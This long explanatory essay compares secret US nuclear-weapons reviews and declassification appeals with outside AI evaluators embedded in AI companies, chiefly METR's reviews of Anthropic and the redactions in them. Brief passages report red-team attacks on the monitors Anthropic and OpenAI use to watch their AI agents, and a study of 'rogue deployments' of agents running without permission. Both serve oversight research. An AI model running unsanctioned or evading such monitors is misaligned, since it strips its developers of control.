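A pit fails when the first stage no longer releases enough energy to set off the second. Scientists call the energy to spare the margin (M), and compare it with their uncertainty (U). If the uncertainty stays constant and ageing reduces the margin by a known amount (S) each year, the margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty after

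T = (M − U) / S years

A hypothetical warhead with a margin of 3 units, an uncertainty of 1 and a loss of 0.01 units of margin a year would last 200 years. One with the same plutonium but a starting margin of 1.2 would last only 20. Some short lifetimes are therefore due more to the original design than to the plutonium, and engineers can lengthen them by increasing the margin in other ways.

JASON concluded that most types of pit had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years", and that the laboratories had clear ways to deal with the rest. Radiation makes some metals swell as tiny holes form inside them, but nobody had seen this in aged pits, and theory suggested it would not happen. Plutonium gets stronger as it ages, but this had been measured only in slow tests at ordinary pressures, so JASON could not tell what it implied for an implosion. JASON also wanted samples with the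 equivalent of a century or more of damage, so that scientists would not have to extrapolate.

The NNSA's announcement used a more cautious estimate from the laboratories, that most pits would last at least 85 years. Even on that estimate, the oldest pits would not need replacing before 2063, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* credits JASON's review with greatly reducing the pressure for large-scale production for some time. The NNSA had paid for a review that weakened the case for its own factory, which is a good reason to take the review seriously.

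### A different emphasis in 2019

The Senate later asked JASON for an update. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US plutonium pit production plans fail to satisfy Congress; further studies underway* (2018) records that senators wanted minimum and likely lifetimes for the pits in current warheads. The NNSA said the work was too much for one summer, and agreed with JASON and Senate staff to start with a short letter. The letter that the NNSA sent to Congress contained no lifetimes (NNSA, 2020).

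JASON wrote that assessments showed no "impending issues for the stockpile". But experiments had found some changes in aged plutonium, the laboratories had not given the research enough priority, and the computer models might not be reliable for old pits. JASON therefore urged the government to restart pit manufacturing "as expeditiously as possible". Its findings and detailed recommendations were in a secret appendix.

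The two reviews are consistent. Even if pits last a century, it could be sensible to build a factory early, because construction takes years and the estimate might be wrong. JASON pointed out that, even if all went well, the stockpile would eventually include 80-year-old pits. By its 2006 estimate, most of those would still work. Without the appendix, readers could not tell whether JASON had found something alarming or only wanted a precaution.

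In July 2026 the NNSA supplied a copy of *Plutonium Aging* (2026), JASON's unclassified summary of a full new review ordered by Congress, with every finding blanked out. It cited an exemption for internal government deliberations, but released the text on 7 August. JASON had found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not call present performance into question. It still recommended having the ability to make plutonium pits, which "may be needed" if ageing caused problems later.

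That is less urgent than the 2019 advice, but both sides could still use it. Fretwell (2026), in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans*, quotes a campaigner who said the ageing argument for new factories "doesn't really hold water", and reports that the NNSA did not agree that the summary helped the critics. The campaigner had the stronger case on urgency, but not on whether the country should ever make pits again. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, found the summary notable mainly for agreeing with earlier assessments. If so, the redacted copy had kept fairly unsurprising conclusions from people debating factories expected to cost more than $30 billion. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that the NNSA was still withholding the full report.

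### The dispute over JASON's 2009 summary

Critics of a published summary can continue the argument if they can appeal to a secret text. In 2009 a House subcommittee wanted an independent review of how the NNSA was extending the lives of old warheads. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) concluded that existing methods could keep the warheads in service for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". The analysts Kristensen and Oelrich called this an "unambiguous rejection" of official claims that reliability required replacement warheads.

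The NNSA released the summary that November, but said that some findings, read without the full secret report, gave "a different perspective". Lobsenz, who covered the release for *Defense Daily*, quotes the agency as saying that the full report supported its approach of choosing methods warhead by warhead. Michael Turner, the subcommittee's senior Republican, then asked the directors of the three weapons laboratories for their views and published their letters in March 2010.

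George Miller of Livermore wrote that without the secret discussion, the summary's findings on long-term viability understated the "challenges and risks". Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* also quotes Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos, who argued that nobody could assume future research would increase confidence in the stockpile. Outsiders could judge Anastasio's point, since it applies to almost any research, but not Miller's, because he was comparing the summary with a text they were not allowed to read.

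Thomas Hunter, who directed the Sandia laboratory, made a more specific objection in *Response to Request Regarding JASON Report on Life Extension Options* (2010). He complained that JASON had studied mainly the nuclear explosive package but stated its findings as if they covered the whole warhead. Old electronics and other non-nuclear parts also wear out, and Sandia thought modern replacements were essential. Yet a footnote in JASON's summary defines "warhead" as the nuclear package and its associated non-nuclear components. Only someone with access to the secret report could tell whether JASON had examined those parts and Hunter disagreed with its conclusions, or whether JASON had claimed more than it studied.

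The directors knew the weapons better than almost anyone, but their laboratories also stood to gain from more work on warheads. They disagreed with JASON less than the dispute suggested. Both sides thought that the programme for inspecting old warheads needed revision and that unstable funding was a problem. The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* notes that none of the directors said the country needed newly designed warheads or nuclear tests. Kramer's *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (2010) reported that in July 2010 all three told senators they were comfortable with a policy of refurbishing and reusing old components wherever possible.

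A panel could make such disputes easier to settle by publishing a list of the parts and warhead types it examined. It could also answer its critics in public, in as much detail as secrecy allows. Without such an answer, a critic with clearance can cast doubt on any public finding just by mentioning the secret report.

### Who belongs to the panel and who pays

Cleared panels need members who can understand the evidence without relying on the people under review to explain it. Few people know that much about nuclear weapons, and most of them learned it inside the programme. Foster had run Livermore and was the Pentagon's head of research when the safety criteria appeared in 1968. That experience helped him recognise a bad answer, but it also meant he was partly reviewing a system he had helped to run. Drell later took part in JASON's 2006 review, as did Freeman Dyson. When two panels share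 members and read the same laboratories' data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels.

JASON chooses its own members, which gives it some protection against a sponsor that wants a friendlier panel. FAS contrasts it with other advisory boards, to which officials could appoint political allies. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), JASON refused in 2002 to let its sponsor, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, choose members. DARPA dropped the group, which had to find another sponsor.

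JASON nearly lost its funding again in 2019. The Pentagon had a five-year contract with MITRE, to which other agencies could add their own studies, that was due to expire on 31 March. Three days before it expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new contract and offered to pay for a single study instead. Aftergood (2019) explains in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* that this would also have stopped other agencies from commissioning work. The responsible Pentagon office refused to discuss its reasons. An AI company can similarly decline to invite an outside evaluator back without criticising anything the evaluator wrote.

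ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reports that the NNSA stepped in to fund JASON for eight months and three studies. This kept JASON going but made it more dependent on an agency whose work it often reviewed. JASON signed its letter urging faster pit production that November. There is no evidence that the money influenced the letter, and JASON had worked for the NNSA in 2006 too, when its findings were much less welcome. But the timing gave critics a reason for suspicion, and the secret appendix made that suspicion hard to dispel.

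Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The Pentagon requested no money for it in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million for overheads. *Pentagon’s Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* (Levinson) puts spending on the whole programme at about $6.6 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of the factories JASON was advising on.

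## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, whereas Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The company decides what the evaluators can see and can usually cut confidential material from what they publish. In one well-documented example, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and by the end six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices.

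### From the public product to the company's own tools

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but the company's filters limit what the tests reveal. If the product won't help with a cyberattack, the tester may not know whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. Models with public weights are easier to test because nobody has to ask permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, whose weights anyone can download.

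A company can give testers more access by switching off the filters or providing a pre-release version. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final candidates for release. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how the company uses the model, how closely the company monitors it or how fast the company's research is moving.

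An evaluator needs the company's private reports, internal test scores and time with its staff to check those things. The company normally selects this material, so the evaluator may never hear about an awkward document. Employee-like access reduces that problem because evaluators can look for material themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given METR's team company equipment and workspace, and lets them use internal tools.

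In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to grade such arrangements. Jacob Charnock and colleagues described three levels of access for testing dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they learn little else about it. At the highest, they can examine and change its internal workings and get comprehensive information about it. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for grading the audit itself. These range from an audit of limited length to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

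METR's biggest study of Anthropic, in the autumn of 2026, would be hard to place on the first scale, because METR got a great deal of information but did not use the unreleased models. It would probably fall in the lower half of the second scale, because METR worked from records and interviews, and a company determined to mislead it could have falsified the records and coached the staff. There is no sign that Anthropic did either, but an audit at the highest level would not have to assume that it hadn't.

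### METR's reviews up to May 2026

For its first review, in October 2025, METR received both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. By comparing them, METR could see exactly what Anthropic was keeping from the public and whether the cuts changed the argument. It could also submit written questions and interview staff. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

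METR (2026) followed this in March with a review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, this time five passages. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions and listed the differences between them. This is useful because a company could otherwise quietly fix the faults an evaluator found, and readers would think the original argument had been sound.

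Evaluators can't tell whether safeguards would work just by reading a report that describes them. In the same month, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified that.

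METR also worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a one-month pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot looked at rogue deployments, meaning AI agents running inside a company without its permission. The companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR told readers it had noted any company redactions that were important to its conclusions.

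The May 2026 review, the most critical, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the staff survey weak and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which could matter in such a small survey. METR's bigger objection was that Anthropic had considered mainly full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal, and so add to the danger, long before it could do all the work.

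METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, but other evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of such reports is evidence only because thousands of people outside Anthropic could use the model. If a company never released a model, an evaluator who found the company's argument inadequate would have much less other evidence to judge the risk by.

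Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in May, and METR did not consider whether the company was right to omit its internal test results and monitoring data from the report. METR therefore told readers that the published argument was weak, but not whether Anthropic could have published a stronger one.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The access included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a model that did not yet exist.

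Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of new models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of which models to include.

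The answer also depends on how much harder the difficult test questions are than the easy ones. The larger the gap, the more a model has improved when it begins to solve the difficult ones. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about this gap, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that its models may be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' models.

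So the test scores alone are compatible with both almost no change in pace and nearly a tripling. METR relied on other evidence to settle on roughly a doubling, and readers could see only some of that evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that by October about 80% of the increase was due to AI, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One researcher reported trying far more ideas because AI had removed the day or two of programming that each one used to need. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

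In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. They conflict less than they seem to with a doubling of overall research speed, because a research project also includes time spent waiting for computers. If staff work takes up half of a project and training runs the other half, making the staff 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

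Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks the central finding is significant despite its limits, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That summary did not mention well-specified tasks or how uncertain the number was.

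### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most important. The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details about forecasts and bottlenecks. Readers learned that METR had found nothing likely to stop the acceleration, which may be the most worrying conclusion in the assessment, but they could not see much of the analysis behind it.

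Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy on new models, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help rivals go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but it does not help a reader judge whether Anthropic and METR are both wrong.

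METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of JASON's letter on plutonium, by contrast, knew there was a secret appendix but had little idea what was in it. Even so, METR thought the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

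Much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it all together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers. If a result has only one sensible interpretation, a competent evaluator can report the conclusion, and readers lose little by not seeing the evidence. But if experts who have seen everything disagree about what it means, readers would learn more from the evidence than from the conclusion.

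Anthropic also withdrew part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed the withdrawal, so readers at least know that the question is open. Withdrawing a check early is in some ways more effective than redaction at keeping information secret, because the evaluator then has no finding to publish or to complain about losing.

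### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

During the same eleven weeks, METR could read the private version of Anthropic's August claim that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the public version to investors as a statement that research was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

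In the private version, Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure might be higher and included numbers that METR could check. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from them that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the public statement was probably true.

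The wording "not yet by a factor of 2" was still misleading. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, and nobody can measure research speed nearly that precisely. A reader might reasonably have guessed a factor of 1.5. Anthropic couldn't defend the wording as a way of protecting secrets either, because its rivals would have learned nothing about how to train a model from "about two, and possibly more".

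The August claim and METR's November estimate both involve a factor of about two, but they measure different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved in earlier years. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its full effect would be somewhat larger, and because the inputs are so uncertain, it could easily be above two.

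METR therefore had good reason to say only that it was "plausible" that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, went further, speaking for herself. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic had made its claim in August, and the correction came in November, when the models it described were more than three months old.

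### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

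The November assessment shows how much a company's power to redact evidence can matter when it cannot veto conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, including the unwelcome one about the warning threshold, but removed most of the best evidence for them. Redaction is much better for readers than a veto, since a company that can suppress a conclusion can make a dangerous model look safe. But a company can also use redactions to make a true warning look so poorly supported that nobody has to respond to it.

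Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. Embedded evaluators' tests are especially hard to repeat because few others have the access to do so.

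In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire study what goes on inside models. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

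Four assessors are better than one if they can check each other's work. If their scopes are separate, they may not be able to, and no assessor may be responsible for a danger that falls between two scopes. An agreed scope does help the assessor, because it makes it harder for the company to drop a question halfway through, as Anthropic did with the computing check. A good agreement would fix the questions in advance and let assessors follow up anything alarming they find.

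When an assessment finds a flaw that attackers could exploit, delaying publication is clearly better than redacting, because the public eventually gets everything. But for a claim about a new model, a delay of a few months could be as bad as a refusal. By then, the company might have replaced the model, and people would have had to decide whether to use or regulate it without the assessment.

### Publishing evidence or trusting evaluators

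Cotra argues that companies should aim for evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a verdict so readers can judge it for themselves. She prefers this to having the public trust an evaluator's verdict. METR's own assessment strongly supports her position. Its team was not unanimous, its benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, and outsiders who saw the data might have noticed something that two and a half people had missed.

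Companies reply that publishing some of the evidence would be dangerous or harm their business. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and that some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It offers evaluators deep access instead. The company is right that a detailed account of how its algorithms improved would be valuable to rivals, and that most readers could not interpret the raw data without help.

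Neither point justifies withholding everything that is awkward to publish. A company could release a rounded number instead of an exact one, or publish last year's measurements once its rivals have caught up. It could also show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator who had not seen the first one's conclusions. If both reached about the same figure, readers would have a reason to believe it without seeing the evidence. At present, readers have only METR's word and the agreement of the company under review. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them. He wants Congress to see the full version.

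The security objection applies to the evaluators themselves, because a spy could bribe, deceive or hack anyone with access. Adding six evaluators to 3,000 employees would raise the risk by 0.2% if every insider were equally likely to leak, but the increase could be larger because the evaluators belong to a separate organisation with its own computers and probably a smaller security team. If that organisation works for several companies, a thief might get secrets from all of them at once.

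METR disclosed in August 2026 that someone had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that attackers had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. These incidents were fairly minor, but they happened before METR moved six people into Anthropic, and it is surely a more valuable target now.

It is sensible to make evaluators work on the company's own equipment, as Anthropic does, because secret files never have to leave the building and a break-in at METR's offices would expose less. But the evaluators lose some privacy, since the company could in principle see which files they open and prepare its answers accordingly. The company can also keep evaluators away from the weights, which METR did not need to study research speed.

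### How independent METR is

Anthropic chose METR as an outside evaluator. Anthropic's published criteria say that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and that they need expertise in how tests can go wrong. Few organisations have that expertise, and the people who do tend to know one another. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stand aside under the same rules.

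METR disclosed a more specific conflict in November. One member of its team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Disclosure and review are reasonable remedies for one case, but the general problem is harder to fix because the people best able to evaluate Anthropic are also people it would like to hire, and even an honest evaluator might be a little gentler with a possible employer.

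Payment is a smaller concern. METR takes no money from companies for these assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it used mostly to analyse data in the Anthropic study. This makes its work mildly dependent on the companies, though it could presumably pay for some of that use. But METR cannot do these assessments without the companies' internal records, which it cannot buy.

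Evaluators now get more time, but still not much. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, three weeks for each attack on a monitoring system, and eleven weeks for the study of research speed. That study had two and a half people, so it amounted to about half a year of one person's time on what may be the most important question about the company. Anthropic's internal lead over the best public model also averages about eleven weeks, so by the time METR finished, the public could have had a model as good as the best internal one from August. Permanent access should help, because evaluators won't have to start over for each report.

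METR's record is some evidence against Gyges. It called Anthropic's argument inadequate in May, complained about the redactions in November and said that the company might have missed its own warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have done all three. But in each review METR agreed with Anthropic that the current risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks the risk is high and Anthropic disagrees while it has a valuable model ready to use.

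Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic would face criticism for doing so, since it has publicly promised this access and METR would presumably say that it had ended. The company would face much less criticism if it became slower to answer questions, or more generous with evaluators who complained less. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

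## Declassification reviews and redaction rules

METR can object to Anthropic's redactions, but nobody can overrule them. With US government secrets, anyone can ask the agency to reconsider whether a document should stay secret, and for most kinds of secret a panel outside the agency can order its release. But that panel has no authority over nuclear weapons secrets, and some of the most important evidence about nuclear safety came out more than 40 years late.

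### How a declassification review works

An executive order sets the rules for ordinary national security secrets. Anyone can start a review by describing a document well enough for the agency that holds it to find it. A reviewer then checks the document against a classification guide, which lists topics and how secret each one is. The people who wrote the guide have already weighed how much damage each kind of disclosure would do, so the reviewer mostly matches passages to topics. The executive order forbids officials to keep something secret just to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

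If the agency refuses to release the document, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). President Clinton created this panel by executive order in 1995, according to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*. Senior officials from several departments and agencies sit on the panel and decide by majority vote. Their rulings bind the whole government, and only the President can reverse them.

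Restricted Data, the born-secret category, has its own rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, officials could release it only if publication would not harm the country's defence. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which lets officials accept a small danger. Quist says Congress wanted more information released, and that the new act also required officials to review the category continuously.

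In 1998 the Energy Department adopted a rule that listed 14 areas of information to presume open and 6 to presume secret. Officials had to consider whether information was already widely known, whether it would help another country build a bomb, and whether the public would benefit from it. If they had significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they had to release the information. Quist doubts that the Atomic Energy Act allows this last requirement.

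Officials can also move information about the military use of weapons, such as their numbers and locations, into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, it is still secret. The Energy and Defense departments must agree before releasing it, and the President decides if they can't.

ISCAP cannot declassify either nuclear category. A requester can appeal within the Energy Department or sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges usually defer to the government on such secrets, so an outsider can do little about a refusal. For example, the Federation of American Scientists asked for the number of US warheads in 2018, a figure the government had published for earlier years. In April 2019 the Energy Department replied that it could not declassify the number "at this time", and gave no reason. The government released the figure in October 2021, under a different president.

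### How often the panel overrules agencies

ISCAP has overruled agencies in most of the cases it has decided. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) reports that between 1996 and the 2015 financial year, ISCAP reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, or about three quarters. It released 694 in full.

The rate has varied. ISOO, the office that oversees government secrecy, put it at 83% for the period up to September 1999. In 2002 the panel released at least part of 67 of 101 documents, according to ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003). A later count in FAS's *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives 64% for the first 1,195 documents. The total had reached three quarters by 2015, so the rate for the remaining documents must have been roughly 85%.

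People appeal when they think they have a good case, and a partial release may be only a few sentences, so these figures don't show that agencies are wrong about three quarters of their secrets. But the panel's members come from the agencies that keep the secrets. Aftergood (2009) points out in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy* that each release overruled one of these member agencies, even though the members might be expected to side with one another. Officials seem to be much better at recognising unnecessary secrecy in other agencies than in their own.

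The panel's main weakness is delay. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) says that more than 1,200 appeals are waiting. The panel averaged about 120 documents a year up to 2015. At that pace, clearing the appeals would take ten years even if each concerned only one document. More than half of them reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline. Under procedures ISOO issued in August 2026, the panel will vote on whether to send such appeals back to the agencies. It will also look for rulings that can settle many appeals at once.

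### The Smyth Report and the first guide

The first big release of nuclear information came before any of these procedures existed. On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army published a history of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. It explained the physics of fission and the main ways of producing uranium and plutonium for bombs. It left out most of the chemistry of plutonium, as well as implosion, the method that set off the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs. Princeton University Press later sold more than 100,000 copies.

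The Army chose all the information in the Smyth Report, which told readers far more than they had known a week earlier. The report also told people who had worked on the bomb what they could now discuss, and therefore what they could not. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), a review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, quotes his observation that "disclosure could be a form of control as well".

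The Army also found that it could not easily take information back. For the Princeton edition, it cut a sentence about how waste products can choke a reactor, but the physicist Arnold Kramish later noticed that the sentence appeared in the Soviet translation. Someone in Moscow had presumably compared the two American versions, and the cut would have shown them which sentence mattered.

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, asked a committee of seven scientists what to release next. The physicist Richard Tolman chaired it, and its members included Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. They sorted topics into those to release at once, those to release later if it would benefit the country, and those to keep secret. They thought secrecy might help if a war came within five or ten years, but that open science would make the country stronger over twenty years.

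In early 1946, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, approved a declassification guide. Reviewers could then apply the same rules to thousands of papers without asking him about each one. But the guide was mainly meant to release useful science, and it did little to help anyone check whether atomic weapons were safe.

### The openness initiative and the re-review

On 7 December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced that the United States had carried out 204 nuclear tests without telling the public, about a fifth of the 1,051 tests it then acknowledged. Over the next few years she released a complete list of tests and their yields, the amounts of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country held, and most of its secret research on fusion with lasers and similar methods.

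In 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an outside group, used seismic records to identify more than a hundred unannounced tests. The list of tests later showed that the council was right that the government was hiding tests on a large scale, but that it had missed many of them.

The plutonium figures, published in full in 1996, let people check a claim about safety. The government had made or acquired 111.4 tonnes since the 1940s and could not account for 2.8 tonnes of it, enough for more than 450 bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained about 6 kilograms. The Department of Energy attributed the gap mostly to poor early measurements and material stuck in pipes and equipment. That is plausible, and there is no evidence of theft on that scale. But with 2.5% of its plutonium unaccounted for, the government could not have used its accounts to rule out a theft of a few kilograms,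 and the public did not know this until 1996.

O'Leary also began the Fundamental Classification Policy Review, in which experts spent a year reviewing the department's secrecy rules. They reported in early 1997 and favoured stronger protection for a narrower range of secrets. Designs that would help someone build a weapon stayed secret. The review was meant to have a lasting effect after O'Leary left, but it had less influence than she did. Secrecy News, whose author was close to the initiative, concludes that her successors were more like her predecessors than like her, and that choosing an open-minded head of department matters more than improving the wording of a rule.

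Under Clinton's 1995 order, agencies opened old files in bulk, and some contained nuclear secrets that nobody had noticed. In 1998 Congress required closer checks before further releases, and the next year it extended the checks to files already open to the public. By 2006 the Energy Department had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or roughly one in 30,000. The work cost about $22 million, or about $3,300 per page withdrawn.

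The search may still have been worthwhile despite the small number, because a single page can matter. One of the reports on the open shelves at Los Alamos in the 1970s had revealed all three secret ideas in the *Progressive* case. But much of the withdrawn material concerned the past locations and numbers of weapons, and looking for it left reviewers less time to release new documents. During the same period, officials were blacking out the numbers of American missiles in old documents, although a defence secretary had published those numbers in 1971.

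### The Goldsboro memo

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Air Force told the public that the bombs were unarmed and could not have exploded.

The physicist Ralph Lapp, who had worked out much about the Bravo test from its fallout, disagreed with the Air Force. In a 1962 book, he wrote that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed and that only a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Readers had no way to check which account was right.

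In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised a weapons safety department at the Sandia laboratory, checked Lapp's account in a secret memo. He found errors in it, such as a count of six safety devices when there were four. But one of the four did not work in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft had defeated two more. Jones agreed with Lapp that only one low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe, and thought an electrical fault could have bypassed it. He concluded that the bomb had not been safe enough to carry on airborne alert.

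The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a Freedom of Information request, and *The Guardian* published it in September 2013. It is one engineer's judgment, written eight years after the accident, and nobody can say how likely the electrical fault was. But the engineer's job was to know about such risks, and the memo contradicts the official statement that the bombs could not have exploded.

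The memo came out 44 years after Jones wrote it and 51 years after Lapp's book. The public most needed the evidence while bombers were still flying over the United States with hydrogen bombs on board. The Air Force ended those flights in 1968, 45 years before the memo's release. Because Jones wrote the memo after the flights had stopped, even releasing it immediately would have been too late, and the public needed the accident investigators' findings from 1961 instead.

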